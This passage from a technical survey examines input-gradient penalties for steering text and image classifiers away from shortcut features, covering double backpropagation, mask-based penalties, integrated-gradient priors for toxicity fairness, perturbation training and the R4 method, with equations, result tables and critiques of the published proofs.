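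Training a text model also adjusts its inputs, the embeddings, so it can lower the penalty in a way that isn't possible for an image model. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights applied to them leaves all predictions the same, but it halves the gradient and cuts the squared penalty to a quarter. In a ReLU network, a penalty on the logit's gradient shrinks the weights but doesn't act on the embeddings directly. Minimizing the task loss can then lengthen the embeddings to compensate for the smaller weights. Freezing the embeddings prevents this. The rescaling doesn't affect gradient-times-input, because the gradient halves as the input doubles.

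### Time and memory

Etmann counts how often a training step passes a signal through a layer's weights, which takes most of the time in many networks. With $L$ layers, a step without a penalty needs $2L - 1$ of these operations. Penalising the gradient of the task loss raises this to $4L - 1$, and penalising the gradient of a different output generally raises it to $5L - 2$. The task-loss penalty needs fewer because training already requires most of the same backward pass. For 12 layers, the counts are 23, 47 and 58. Penalising the gradient of every class separately repeats most of the work for each class, which would be impractical for a language model, where every token in the vocabulary is a class.

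These counts agree with the results in Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, where the penalty slightly more than doubled the time per batch. Memory use also grows, because the software must keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass until the second has used them. Fel and colleagues note that if the penalty concerns the slope along one known direction, a forward-mode calculation, which computes the derivative during the forward pass, can replace one of the two backward passes.

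### Penalising every input alike

The oldest gradient penalty needs no annotation. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted a network whose output changes little when its input changes slightly, and they report that it generalised better to new characters. They called the method double backpropagation and published a journal article on it in 1992. With today's usual loss, the objective for one example is

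$$\ell + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2^2$$

Ross and Doshi-Velez used this objective to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. A standard attack moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. To first order, this raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x \ell\|_1$, so a model with small gradients should be harder to fool.

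On three sets of images of digits and letters, the penalised networks resisted attacks computed on other models. Networks trained on attacked images sometimes did slightly better against changes no larger than those in their training, but the penalised networks generally did better against larger changes. The penalised networks remained vulnerable to attacks computed on their own gradients. Those attacks also fooled all the other models, and often made the image look like the wrong class. In a study, 11 people judged an altered digit to be the attacker's target in 16.4% of cases for attacks on the penalised network and 2.0% for attacks on an ordinary one.

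Small loss gradients can make a network look robust when it isn't. Distillation, one of the rival defences, trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier copy. On two of the three datasets, it made the loss gradients so small that they rounded to zero, and the attack usually left the image unchanged. The protection disappeared when Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the network on images altered using another model.

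None of these experiments used text. Replacing a word moves its embedding much further than the attacks moved any pixel, so the results are weak evidence about whether a gradient penalty makes a text classifier robust to new wording. A penalty on every input also penalizes reliance on shortcuts and good reasons alike, and the model keeps whichever lowers the task loss more.

Ross and colleagues suggest a way to search for other reasons behind a prediction without annotation. They train a model, mark the inputs with the largest gradients (usually those at least 0.67 times the largest), and train a new model with a penalty on the gradients of the marked inputs. Repeating this yields models that rely on different features, and an expert can choose among them. On the posts from Christian and atheist groups, the words with the largest gradients changed from round to round and mostly remained sensible.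 Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable, so the expert would have to check both which words each model uses and how well it generalises.

### Letting the gradient choose what to mask

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, had a different aim. They wanted clearer importance scores, with gradients near zero for irrelevant inputs. Their method ranks the words of each training text by gradient and replaces the lowest-ranked ones with the nearest high-ranked word before them. If "awful" and "dull" rank highest, "awful plot and dull acting" becomes "awful awful awful dull dull". The loss then asks for similar predictions on the original text $x$ and the altered text $\tilde{x}$:

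$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. The gradient only decides which words to replace, so the method needs no second derivatives. It isn't cheap, though. It doubled the memory needed, and on a set of small photographs an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 75 seconds instead of 24.

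The altered input consists of real words, which is an advantage for text. But the slope between two distant points can be nonzero even when the predictions at those points are equal. The ranking is also questionable, because it adds up the components of each word's gradient, and that sum depends on the arbitrary axes of the embedding space. As written, the formula also doesn't take absolute values, so it would replace words with strongly negative sums first.

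On film reviews, the method raised the comprehensiveness of an LSTM's gradient scores from 0.200 to 0.240 and improved sufficiency from 0.042 to 0.013. The gains were smaller on two other text datasets, where randomly chosen words had better sufficiency than the top-ranked words, with or without the new training. On artificial time series, precision relative to random scores rose for all six scoring methods with a convolutional network but fell for five of the six with a transformer.

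The text results are hard to interpret because they compare two different models. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) warns against ranking text classifiers by measures such as sufficiency, because models respond differently to partly masked text even when their explanations are equally good. Here, one model was trained on altered text, and the extra loss trains for almost the same thing that sufficiency measures. The importance scores may also have become clearer, but these figures can't separate that improvement from the effect of the training itself. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) also trains on the model's own ranking of words, at 2.1 times the usual training time, and measures success by sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

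This kind of training does not correct a mistaken ranking. A classifier that has learned to rely on "13" would rank that token highly and be trained to predict without the rest of the post.

### What the choice of output does

A linear model with two classes shows what each version of the penalty rewards. Let the logit be $S = w \cdot x$ and the probability of the positive class $p = 1/(1 + e^{-S})$, and let $y$ be 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. Then

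$$\nabla S = w \qquad \nabla p = p(1-p)\,w \qquad \nabla \ell = (p - y)\,w$$

Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all the classes. For two classes, the terms are $\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,w$ and $\nabla \log(1-p) = -p\,w$, so

$$\nabla\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1 - 2p)\,w$$

Every version is the weight vector times a factor $c$ that depends only on the prediction and, for the loss, the label. The squared penalty contains $c^2$, which takes these values for a positive text:

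| Output | Factor $c$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | $p(1-p)$ | 0.063 | 0.0081 | 0.0001 |
| Task loss | $p - 1$ | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Summed log-probabilities | $1 - 2p$ | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Now let $A_{nj}$ be 1 if the penalty applies to feature $j$ in text $n$, and 0 otherwise. Double backpropagation sets every $A_{nj}$ to 1, while a penalty on marked words sets only some of them. The total penalty is

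$$\lambda \sum_{n} \sum_{j} A_{nj}\,(c_n w_j)^2 = \lambda \sum_j \Big(\sum_n A_{nj}\, c_n^2\Big)\, w_j^2$$

Ordinary weight decay multiplies $w_j^2$ by the same coefficient for every feature. Here, each feature's coefficient is the sum of $c_n^2$ over the texts where the penalty applies to that feature. If the output is the logit, every $c_n^2$ is 1, so the coefficient is the number of those texts.

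The formula assumes each word has its own weight, as it does with the word-frequency inputs Ross and colleagues used for newsgroup posts. If a model instead adds up the embeddings and applies one weight vector to the sum, every token has the same input gradient, and penalising it for "13" also shrinks the weights applied to "church". Gradient-times-input can single out "13" because it includes that token's embedding.

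Every factor except the logit's also depends on $w$, so a model can lower the penalty by changing its confidence. With one feature and $x = 1$, raising the weight from 1 to 5 moves $p$ from 0.73 to 0.993 and lowers the squared probability gradient from 0.039 to 0.0011. The model then relies on the feature five times as much, but its penalty is 35 times smaller. Penalizing the gradient of the task loss has the same weakness on texts that the model classifies correctly, including those where a shortcut works well.

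Using the summed log-probabilities has the opposite effect, pushing the model towards undecided predictions. The penalty does not detect a shortcut when other evidence cancels it. If "13" adds 3 to the logit and the remaining words subtract 3, then $p$ is 0.5 and the penalty is zero, although the model relies heavily on "13".

Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked best in practice, which fits this analysis. But the log-probability of the predicted class alone did about as well as the sum, even though its factor shrinks with confidence. Perhaps the penalty has most of its effect early in training, before the model becomes confident. For robustness to attacks, Ross and Doshi-Velez got slightly better results with the task loss than with the summed log-probabilities, which sometimes made training unstable.

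They left penalties on logits to future work. In the linear model, such a penalty has a constant factor. Taking the difference between two logits would cancel any change common to both.

### Setting the weight of the penalty

The penalty weight $\lambda$ hardly matters when a linear model can reach the lowest possible task loss without using a given direction in its inputs. Fel and colleagues prove that every positive $\lambda$ then leads to such a solution. The result holds for penalties on the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, because all three reduce to a positive constant times $(w \cdot v)^2$. Usually, however, a shortcut does lower the training loss, and $\lambda$ then determines how much of that reduction is lost.

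Researchers normally choose such a setting by its accuracy on validation data held back from training. This method fails when the validation data contain the same shortcut. For example, Ross and colleagues added a grey square to images of digits, with a shade that revealed the digit. Their network reached 99.6% on the training images, compared with 98% for the same network on ordinary digits, but only 55% on test images where the shade was random. Validation images with the revealing squares would have favoured a penalty weight of zero.

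They recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the task loss are about equally large. Test accuracy was highest in that range, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger $\lambda$, the task loss became negligible and the model did no better than guessing. They used a weight of 1,000 in most experiments, but that number can't be carried over to another model because the size of the penalty depends on the length of the embeddings and on which output is differentiated. At $p = 0.99$, the squared penalty is nearly 10,000 times larger for the summed log-probabilities than for the probability. For the summed version, comparing the penalty with the task loss is unreliable at the start of training, when predictions near 0.5 make the penalty almost vanish.

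Large penalty weights can also make training fragile. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* found that, at the weights needed to match training on attacked images, accuracy collapsed if the learning rate was too high or the optimiser didn't adapt its step sizes.

Ross and Doshi-Velez could use validation data to choose $\lambda$ because they could simulate the conditions they cared about. They attacked the validation images and chose the $\lambda$ with the highest accuracy on them, among values that kept accuracy on unaltered images at 97% or more of its usual level. For a shortcut in text, the equivalent is a small validation set in which someone has removed or reversed the shortcut. Building this set requires knowing what the shortcut is, which is also required to mark the words to penalise.

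## Penalising gradients on words that should not matter

Someone who knows the shortcut can mark it in the training data, so that the gradient penalty applies only to the marked inputs. Ross and colleagues introduced this training method in 2017, and it worked in all three of their experiments with marked inputs. But the penalty controls only the slope of the output at the training examples, and a model can depend heavily on a word even where that slope is almost zero. Later methods therefore also control how much the output changes when the marked inputs change.

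### The loss and the mask

The marks form a mask $A$ with one row per training example, where $A_{nd} = 1$ means that feature $d$ should not matter to the prediction for example $n$. With $N$ examples, $K$ classes and $D$ features, the loss has three terms:

$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

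The first term is the cross-entropy, which rewards correct predictions. Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The second term penalises reliance on the marked inputs. It is the sum of the squared marked entries in the input gradient of the summed log-probabilities. The third term is weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. Later experiments suggest that weight decay accounts for much of the method's effect.

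If a newsgroup post classifier has one input per word, an annotator could put a 1 in the column for "13" in every post. In a model with embeddings, each token has many input numbers, and all of them need a 1.

One could also demand large gradients on the inputs that should matter. Ross and colleagues decided against this because relevant inputs should often have small gradients far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients ought to be. If a review full of praise already has a 99% probability of being positive, slightly strengthening the word "superb" should hardly change that probability. Zero is an easier target because it is right for an irrelevant input whatever the scale of the model.

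They also considered deleting the marked inputs, but preferred a penalty because annotators make mistakes, and a penalty discourages the use of a feature without forbidding it. Each example has its own row of marks, so a word can be irrelevant in one text and relevant in another. They avoided training on copies of the data with the irrelevant parts altered, because that requires rules for making the alterations.

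### Experiments with a known shortcut

Decoy MNIST adds a grey square to a random corner of each digit image. In the training images, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so a zero came with a white square and a nine with a dark grey one. Penalising gradients on the marked squares raised accuracy on test images with random shades from 55% to 96%, the same as on ordinary digits. A network that still relied on the shades couldn't have reached 96%. This result doesn't depend on any importance score, so it is good evidence that the penalty changed what the network used.

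In the next experiment, each of the table's 100 rows joined four measurements of an iris flower to 30 measurements from a breast cancer dataset, and either part could predict the label. Over 350 random splits of the data, an ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy, but only 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test rows. When they marked those four columns as irrelevant during training, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

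One experiment tested how many examples need marks, using images of 5 × 5 pixels in which either of two rules gave the right class. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant made the network use the top row instead, but this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included marked images, 50 were enough. Over a wide range of penalty weights and numbers of marks, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

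These counts come from one artificial task with a clean alternative rule. On the same task, marking the corners lowered accuracy when the training set was small, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn. Marking everything except the corners raised accuracy, and the network reached 95% with fewer than 100 images instead of almost 10,000.

None of these experiments tested marked words. The newsgroup posts were used only to compare the method with LIME and to search for alternative models by marking the inputs with the largest gradients and training again. On the digits, one round of this search restored the baseline accuracy without any human marks, although some later models relied on the grey squares again. On the flower and cancer data, later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy, so choosing the model with the best training accuracy would have meant keeping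 the one that relied on the flowers.

The search can also fail at the first step. In his thesis, Ross describes points in a plane, with one class in the upper right quadrant and the other in the lower left. A vertical or horizontal line could separate them using only one feature. But the first network learned a diagonal boundary, with large gradients for both features, so the next mask covered both. He proposed training several different models at the same time instead.

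### Identity terms in a toxicity classifier

Liu and Avci (2019) then tested the approach on text in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*. They trained a convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.7% of them labelled toxic. The ordinary network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. It had learned that certain identity terms often occur in abusive comments.

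Instead of a single gradient, they penalised the integrated-gradients score of each term, computed for the probability that the comment is toxic. If $a_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $t_i$ the score it ought to have, the loss is

$$L = \ell + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} (a_i - t_i)^2$$

where $I$ contains the tokens on a list. For the identity terms, the target $t_i$ was zero. After this training, the two sentences had probabilities of 0.141 and 0.144.

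The real test comments contain the same bias as the training data, so Liu and Avci also tested on template sentences, such as "Being ... is wonderful" and "I hate ...", with many identity terms filling the blank. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a toxic sentence gets a higher score than a harmless one. The false-positive gap is the sum, over all identity terms, of the absolute difference between the term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. The false-negative gap is the same sum for false-negative rates. The F1 score combines precision and recall on the real comments.

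| Training | F1, real comments | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| More weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Every identity term replaced by one token | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Identity-term scores penalised | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added to a trained model for two epochs | 0.720 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

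Replacing every identity term with the same token removes both gaps, because all the versions of a template become identical. It is also much simpler than a penalty. On these figures, its disadvantage is lower accuracy on real comments, which Liu and Avci attribute to lost information. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because accuracy fell by 2.1 points on comments with identity terms and by 1.6 points on all comments. Unless about three quarters of the comments contain such a term, accuracy must also have fallen on comments that the replacement left unchanged. An explanation for that drop would make the comparison more convincing.

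The gain from the penalty itself is easier to accept because, as with the digits, the evidence comes from the model's predictions when the term changes, not from the importance scores. The embeddings also changed. In the ordinary network, the nearest neighbours of "gay" were mostly insults, while in the penalised one the nearest was the padding token. The penalty caused this change indirectly. Liu and Avci treated the embeddings along the integration path as constants when they differentiated the penalty, so only the cross-entropy could update the embeddings as they adjusted to the changed layers above.

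The penalty is slow to compute. With 50 steps along the path, training took 30 minutes instead of 1 minute, and with 10 steps it took 6 minutes. Adding the penalty for two epochs to a model that was already trained gave most of the benefit, which would be useful if the original training was slow.

Liu and Avci point out that their classifier also ignores an identity term when someone uses it as an insult. A person has to write the list of terms, as with a blacklist, and whoever writes the templates may introduce their own biases.

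They also reversed the penalty to help with scarce data, giving each word in a list of toxic words a target score of 1 and training on small fractions of the comments. With 1% or 5% of the data, the network was much more accurate than one trained without the penalty, though the advantage shrank as the data grew. But when data were scarcest, simply calling a comment toxic if it contained a listed word was more accurate than either network, so the penalty mainly brought the network closer to the accuracy of the word list alone. The target is also inconsistent for comments with more than one listed word. Integrated gradients add up to a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so two listed words can both score 1 only if the other words' scores total −1 or less.

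### When a small gradient hides a large effect

Ross and colleagues based their method on the premise that constraining a faithful explanation changes the model's behaviour. Their penalty requires something more specific, namely that a feature with a small gradient has little influence. A function of one number is enough to refute this. Let $m$ be a shortcut that is 1 in positive training texts and −1 in negative ones, and suppose a unit in the network computes

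$$f(m) = \tanh(10m) \qquad\qquad f'(m) = 10\big(1 - \tanh^2(10m)\big)$$

The slope is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$ at both $m = 1$ and $m = -1$. The squared penalty is about $7 \times 10^{-15}$, which is negligible even with a weight of 1,000. But flipping $m$ from 1 to −1 changes the output by 2, which is its full range.

The penalty can even push the model the wrong way. Replace the 10 with a weight $a$ that training can adjust. At $m = 1$ the slope is then $a(1 - \tanh^2 a)$:

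| Weight $a$ | Slope at $m = 1$ | Change in output when $m$ flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 0.77 | 0.45 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.00000008 | 2.00 |

The slope is largest near $a = 0.77$. Below that value, reducing the penalty makes $a$ smaller, as intended. Above it, reducing the penalty makes $a$ larger, so the unit relies more on the shortcut while the penalty falls. Strong enough weight decay can prevent this by pulling $a$ back towards zero.

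Differentiating the logit doesn't help here, because the saturated unit is inside the network. Penalising curvature at the same point doesn't help either, since the second derivative at $m = 1$ is only about $-1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. Real networks do move towards such flat spots. On a simple problem with two inputs, Ross found that a gradient penalty much larger than the cross-entropy led the network to zero its gradients in certain regions, usually near the edge of the training data. A penalty on the second derivatives worked better there, though computing them exactly multiplies the amount of computation by the number of inputs.

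A likely reason the penalty worked on the digits is that the grey squares came in ten shades. To use the shades and still avoid the penalty, a network would have needed an output that was flat at all ten and changed in between, and a small network with weight decay doesn't easily learn such a function. A word in a text is closer to the two-valued $m$, because it is either there or not. The embeddings of different words also lie far apart, so to avoid the penalty a model needs flat spots only around a few embeddings.

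Integrated gradients do better on this example. With a zero reference, $m = 1$ gets a score of $\tanh(10) - \tanh(0)$, almost exactly 1, and Liu and Avci's penalty would act on it. For a single feature, a zero score means that the real input gives the same output as the reference. If that held for every identity term, swapping one for another would not change the output. With many tokens the scores are less conclusive, because positive and negative gradients along the path can cancel.

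### Changing the marked features during training

A more direct remedy is to change the marked features during training and require the right answer anyway. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, replace the gradient penalty with

$$\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + A_n \odot \delta), y_n\big)$$

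Here $\delta$ is a change of at most $\kappa$ in each number, and multiplying it by the mask confines it to the marked features. The loss therefore includes the worst result that a change of that size can cause. In the tanh example, $\kappa = 2$ lets $m$ reach −1, where the false evidence raises the loss. With $\kappa = 0.5$, $m$ gets no lower than 0.5, where the output is still 0.9999, so the shortcut adds almost nothing to the loss. $\kappa$ has to be large enough to cover the values that the feature might really take.

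Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. One averages the loss over random changes. Another searches for a harmful change by gradient ascent, which may miss the worst one. The third, interval bound propagation, works layer by layer, calculating a range for each unit that is certain to contain all its possible values. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower end of each input's range where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. At the last layer, the method combines the lowest possible logit of the correct class with the highest possible logits of the others, and trains the network on the result.

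The calculated range always contains the true result but can be much wider than necessary. If two units both copy an input between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the calculated range is −2 to 2. This excess width grows with depth. Heo and colleagues advise using the intervals only for networks with fewer than four layers, which rules out BERT.

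They demonstrated the problem with gradient penalties on a network with two inputs, one of which was irrelevant. The penalty made the gradient for the irrelevant input zero at all the training points, but the decision boundary still curved with that input's value. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, and training with intervals made it nearly straight without any weight decay. They support this with two theorems about Gaussian processes, a family of smooth random functions, but their evidence for neural networks is experimental. They argue that zero slopes at the training points keep the output stable elsewhere only if the functions are very smooth. When the model is trained on changed inputs, the bound on the output also shrinks as the training covers more of the possible inputs.

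Their experiments used images only. In one dataset, each digit appeared next to a larger decoy that revealed the label, which is a different and harder test than that of Ross and colleagues. Two more contained photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, where the background is misleading, and of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear only next to harmless ones. For a fourth, with photographs of objects, they measured how sensitive each model was to relevant regions compared with irrelevant ones, and the combination of searched changes and gradient penalty did best. For the other three, these are the accuracies for the group of images on which each model did worst:

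| Training | Digits beside a decoy | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random changes | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Searched changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Intervals | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Searched changes and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

The combinations did far better than either part on the digits, but on the leaves and skin lesions they added little to the searched changes and in one case did slightly worse. Half of each digit image was irrelevant, and changing inputs works poorly with so many marked features. Heo and colleagues show why with a linear model that has $D$ irrelevant features, each equal to the answer, and one relevant feature that equals the answer plus noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random changes, the irrelevant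 features have a combined weight of

$$\frac{D}{D + K}$$

For $K = 10$ this is 9% with one irrelevant feature, 50% with ten and 91% with a hundred. The random changes are independent, so they largely cancel when the model averages over many features.

This matters for text because BERT-base represents a single marked word with 768 numbers. If each number predicted the label and training added independent noise to each, the formula would give them a combined 99% of the weight. Swapping the whole word avoids this because all 768 numbers then change together.

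### Bounding the gradient around each example

The other repair keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to a whole neighbourhood. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, call their method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its loss for one example is

$$\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| < \kappa} \big\| A_n \odot \nabla_x f(x_n + A_n \odot \delta) \big\|_2$$

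The penalty is now the largest gradient on the marked features anywhere within a distance $\kappa$. For $\tanh(10m)$ at $m = 1$, a $\kappa$ slightly above 1 is enough to include $m = 0$, where the slope is 10. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the largest slope in range is only 0.0018, so this fix also works only if $\kappa$ is large enough.

Ghitu and colleagues approximate the maximum in three ways. Rand-R4 draws random changes to the marked features and keeps the worst result. Adv-R4 searches for the worst change by gradient ascent, returning to the permitted range after each step. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 uses intervals, as Heo and colleagues do, but also carries them through the backward pass, which gives a range containing every possible input gradient. The resulting estimate is never below the true maximum but may be far above it.

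As printed, however, all three formulas maximise something else, the change in the gradient:

$$\|\nabla_x f(x_n) - \nabla_x f(x_n + A_n \odot \delta)\|$$

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the change in gradient between the original and changed inputs is zero even if the model relies only on the shortcut. This is easy to fix by adding the original penalty of Ross and colleagues. The gradient at the changed input can't be larger than the gradient at the original input plus the change in gradient, so penalising both would bound the quantity in the stated loss.

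The mathematical argument for R4 also contains an error. Ghitu and colleagues want to show that a bound $G$ on the marked gradient also limits how far the output can move. They expand the output to second order and state that if the gradient is at most $G$ throughout the neighbourhood, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is trivially bounded by $G$. This is false in general. The earlier example $f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ has a slope between 0 and 2 everywhere, but its second derivative reaches 1,000.

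The conclusion survives because the proof doesn't need the Hessian. The change in output is the integral of the slope along the straight line from the original input to the changed one:

$$\big|f(x + A \odot \delta) - f(x)\big| = \Big|\int_0^1 \big(A \odot \nabla f(x + t\,A \odot \delta)\big) \cdot \delta \; dt\Big| \le G\,\|\delta\|_2 \le G\kappa$$

The whole line lies inside the neighbourhood, so the gradient bound applies at every point on it. The resulting mean-value bound is tighter than the published one, $G\kappa(1 + \kappa/2)$. It requires $G$ to be a true upper bound, which only the interval version can supply. It also covers only the neighbourhoods of inputs for which someone has computed $G$.

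Ghitu and colleagues also argue that bounding gradients is better in principle than bounding outputs, but their argument relies on a loose bound. For a linear model whose output changes by at most $\tau$ within a radius $\kappa$, they limit the combined weight of $k$ irrelevant features to $\sqrt{k}\,\tau/\kappa$, which gets weaker as $k$ grows. The factor $\sqrt{k}$ appears only because they bound each weight separately. A change of length $\kappa$ in the direction of the weight vector moves the output by exactly $\kappa$ times that vector's length, so the limit is $\tau/\kappa$ for any number of features. Bounding the gradient is stricter than bounding the output, since it also penalises rapid fluctuations that hardly change the output. Any advantage of R4 has to come from how well the approximations work in training.

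### R4 on BERT

For text, Ghitu and colleagues planted a shortcut in 25,000 film reviews by putting "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In each of the 25,000 test reviews, they inserted one of the two names, chosen at random, in a random position. The mask covered words that an automatic method had identified as misleading.

The methods also needed changes, because small movements of an embedding don't lead to other words. The text version of Rand-R4 swaps marked words for others on the list of misleading words and uses the largest gradients it finds. Adv-R4 goes through the marked words one at a time. At each position it tries the words on the list, keeps the one with the largest loss gradient and moves on, and the penalty then applies to the altered review. Both versions use the gradient itself, so the mismatch in the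 printed formulas doesn't affect them. These are the results in per cent, with those for Decoy MNIST alongside:

| Training | Digits, average | Digits, worst group | Reviews, average | Reviews, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 22.4 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 92.2 | 85.4 | 71.4 | 64.7 |
| Penalty on gradients averaged over altered inputs | 93.3 | 85.3 | 74.0 | 68.6 |
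| Heo and colleagues' intervals and gradient penalty | 93.1 | 88.1 | – | – |
| Rand-R4 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 78.2 | 74.0 |
| Adv-R4 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 83.0 |
| Cert-R4 | 97.0 | 94.7 | – | – |

The simple gradient penalty made a large difference on the reviews, and Adv-R4 added another 15 points on average. The worst-group figures are much less certain, with standard deviations of 19.7 points for the gradient penalty and 12.3 for Adv-R4. There are no interval results for BERT.

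The choice of which output to differentiate may explain part of the gain. The text versions penalise the gradient of the task loss, which is close to zero when the model is confident and right. A model that relies on the name "spielberg" is confident and right on a positive review that contains it, so the penalty is small. Swapping the name for "jonah" makes the same model confidently wrong, and the loss gradient becomes large. In the linear model with two classes, the squared penalty contains a factor that rises from 0.0001 to 0.98 when the probability of the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

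But swapping words loses the mean-value bound, which needs a small gradient along the whole line between two embeddings. If a unit in the network computes $\tanh(10m)$, with $m = 1$ for "spielberg" and $m = -1$ for "jonah", the gradient through that unit is tiny at both words, and Adv-R4 would hardly penalise it. The ordinary loss on the swapped review would be high, because the prediction would be wrong. Training on that loss is the objective of Heo and colleagues, with a list of words in place of a range of numbers. It needs no second derivatives and is the obvious alternative to Adv-R4 on text. The comparison on the reviews doesn't include it, so it is unclear whether the gradient penalty contributes anything beyond the swapped words.

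Weight decay may also explain some of the older penalties' success. When Ghitu and colleagues reduced the share of digit images with masks and left the weight decay unchanged, accuracy with these penalties hardly changed. It fell quickly when the weight decay was higher or lower than its best value. This fits Heo and colleagues' argument that a gradient penalty works only in a smooth enough model. Experiments on such a penalty should therefore include a model with the same weight decay and no mask.

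The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. R4 kept most of its accuracy with masks on only 20% of the digit images. Masks that were too small did little harm, but masks that were too large also suppressed features the model needed. For text, this would mean marking only clearly misleading words. However, Ghitu and colleagues cite research on images in which reducing a model's reliance on some shortcuts made it rely more on others, so a model may rely more on any shortcut the annotator leaves unmarked.

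## Requiring gradients on the rationale tokens

A penalty on misleading words works only if someone knows which words mislead. Otherwise, annotators would have to mark words as irrelevant, and few words in a text can safely be ruled out. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an expert's importance scores for words in a review that calls a film painful to watch but riveting. The expert scored "but" at 0.7 and "painful" at only 0.1, yet an annotator working through a list of function words might well have ruled out "but".

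Marking the words that support a label is much easier. If a sentence reports an event, most readers can point to the word that names it. *Saliency Learning* (Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues, 2019) therefore trains the model to have suitable gradients on the rationale instead, without constraining the gradients on unmarked words.

### A positive sign

Their loss requires very little of each rationale token. Let $z_i$ be 1 if token $i$ belongs to the rationale and 0 otherwise, and let $g_{ij}$ be the derivative of the model's prediction for the correct label. Then

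$$L = \ell + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\Big(0,\; -z_i \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_{ij}\Big)$$

The assumption is that a word supporting the label should raise the prediction. The penalty is zero whenever the summed gradient is positive, however small. A text without marks adds nothing to the penalty, so annotators don't have to mark all of the data.

The loss has a weakness because it uses the sum of the gradient's components, which measures the slope along the arbitrary all-ones direction. Take token C from the example of the six formulas, with embedding (−2, 1) and gradient (−1, 0.5). Its contribution by the dot product is +2.5, but its gradient sums to −0.5, so the loss penalises it by 0.5. The most direct way to remove the penalty is to add 0.25 to both components, which changes the gradient to (−0.75, 0.75) and lowers the token's contribution to 2.25. With the opposite gradient, (1, −0.5), the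 token would count against the label by 2.5, but the loss would not penalise it. Replacing the sum with the dot product would fix both cases. In BERT, where layer normalisation makes the sum zero, the loss would have no effect.

Ghaeini and colleagues used small convolutional networks on two tasks. In the first, the network decides whether a sentence mentions an event, and the rationale is the event's trigger, such as "attack". The sentences came from two collections, ACE and ERE, whose annotators had already marked the triggers. In the second, the network decides whether a sentence from a children's book contains the word missing from a query, and the rationale is that word. The missing word was a name in one dataset and a common noun in the other. The researchers applied the penalty to the word embeddings and to two later layers. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training and then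 for training with the penalty, in per cent:

| Dataset | F1 | Marked words with a positive sum, embeddings | Marked positions with a positive gradient, decision layer | Relative fall in detected positives without the marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
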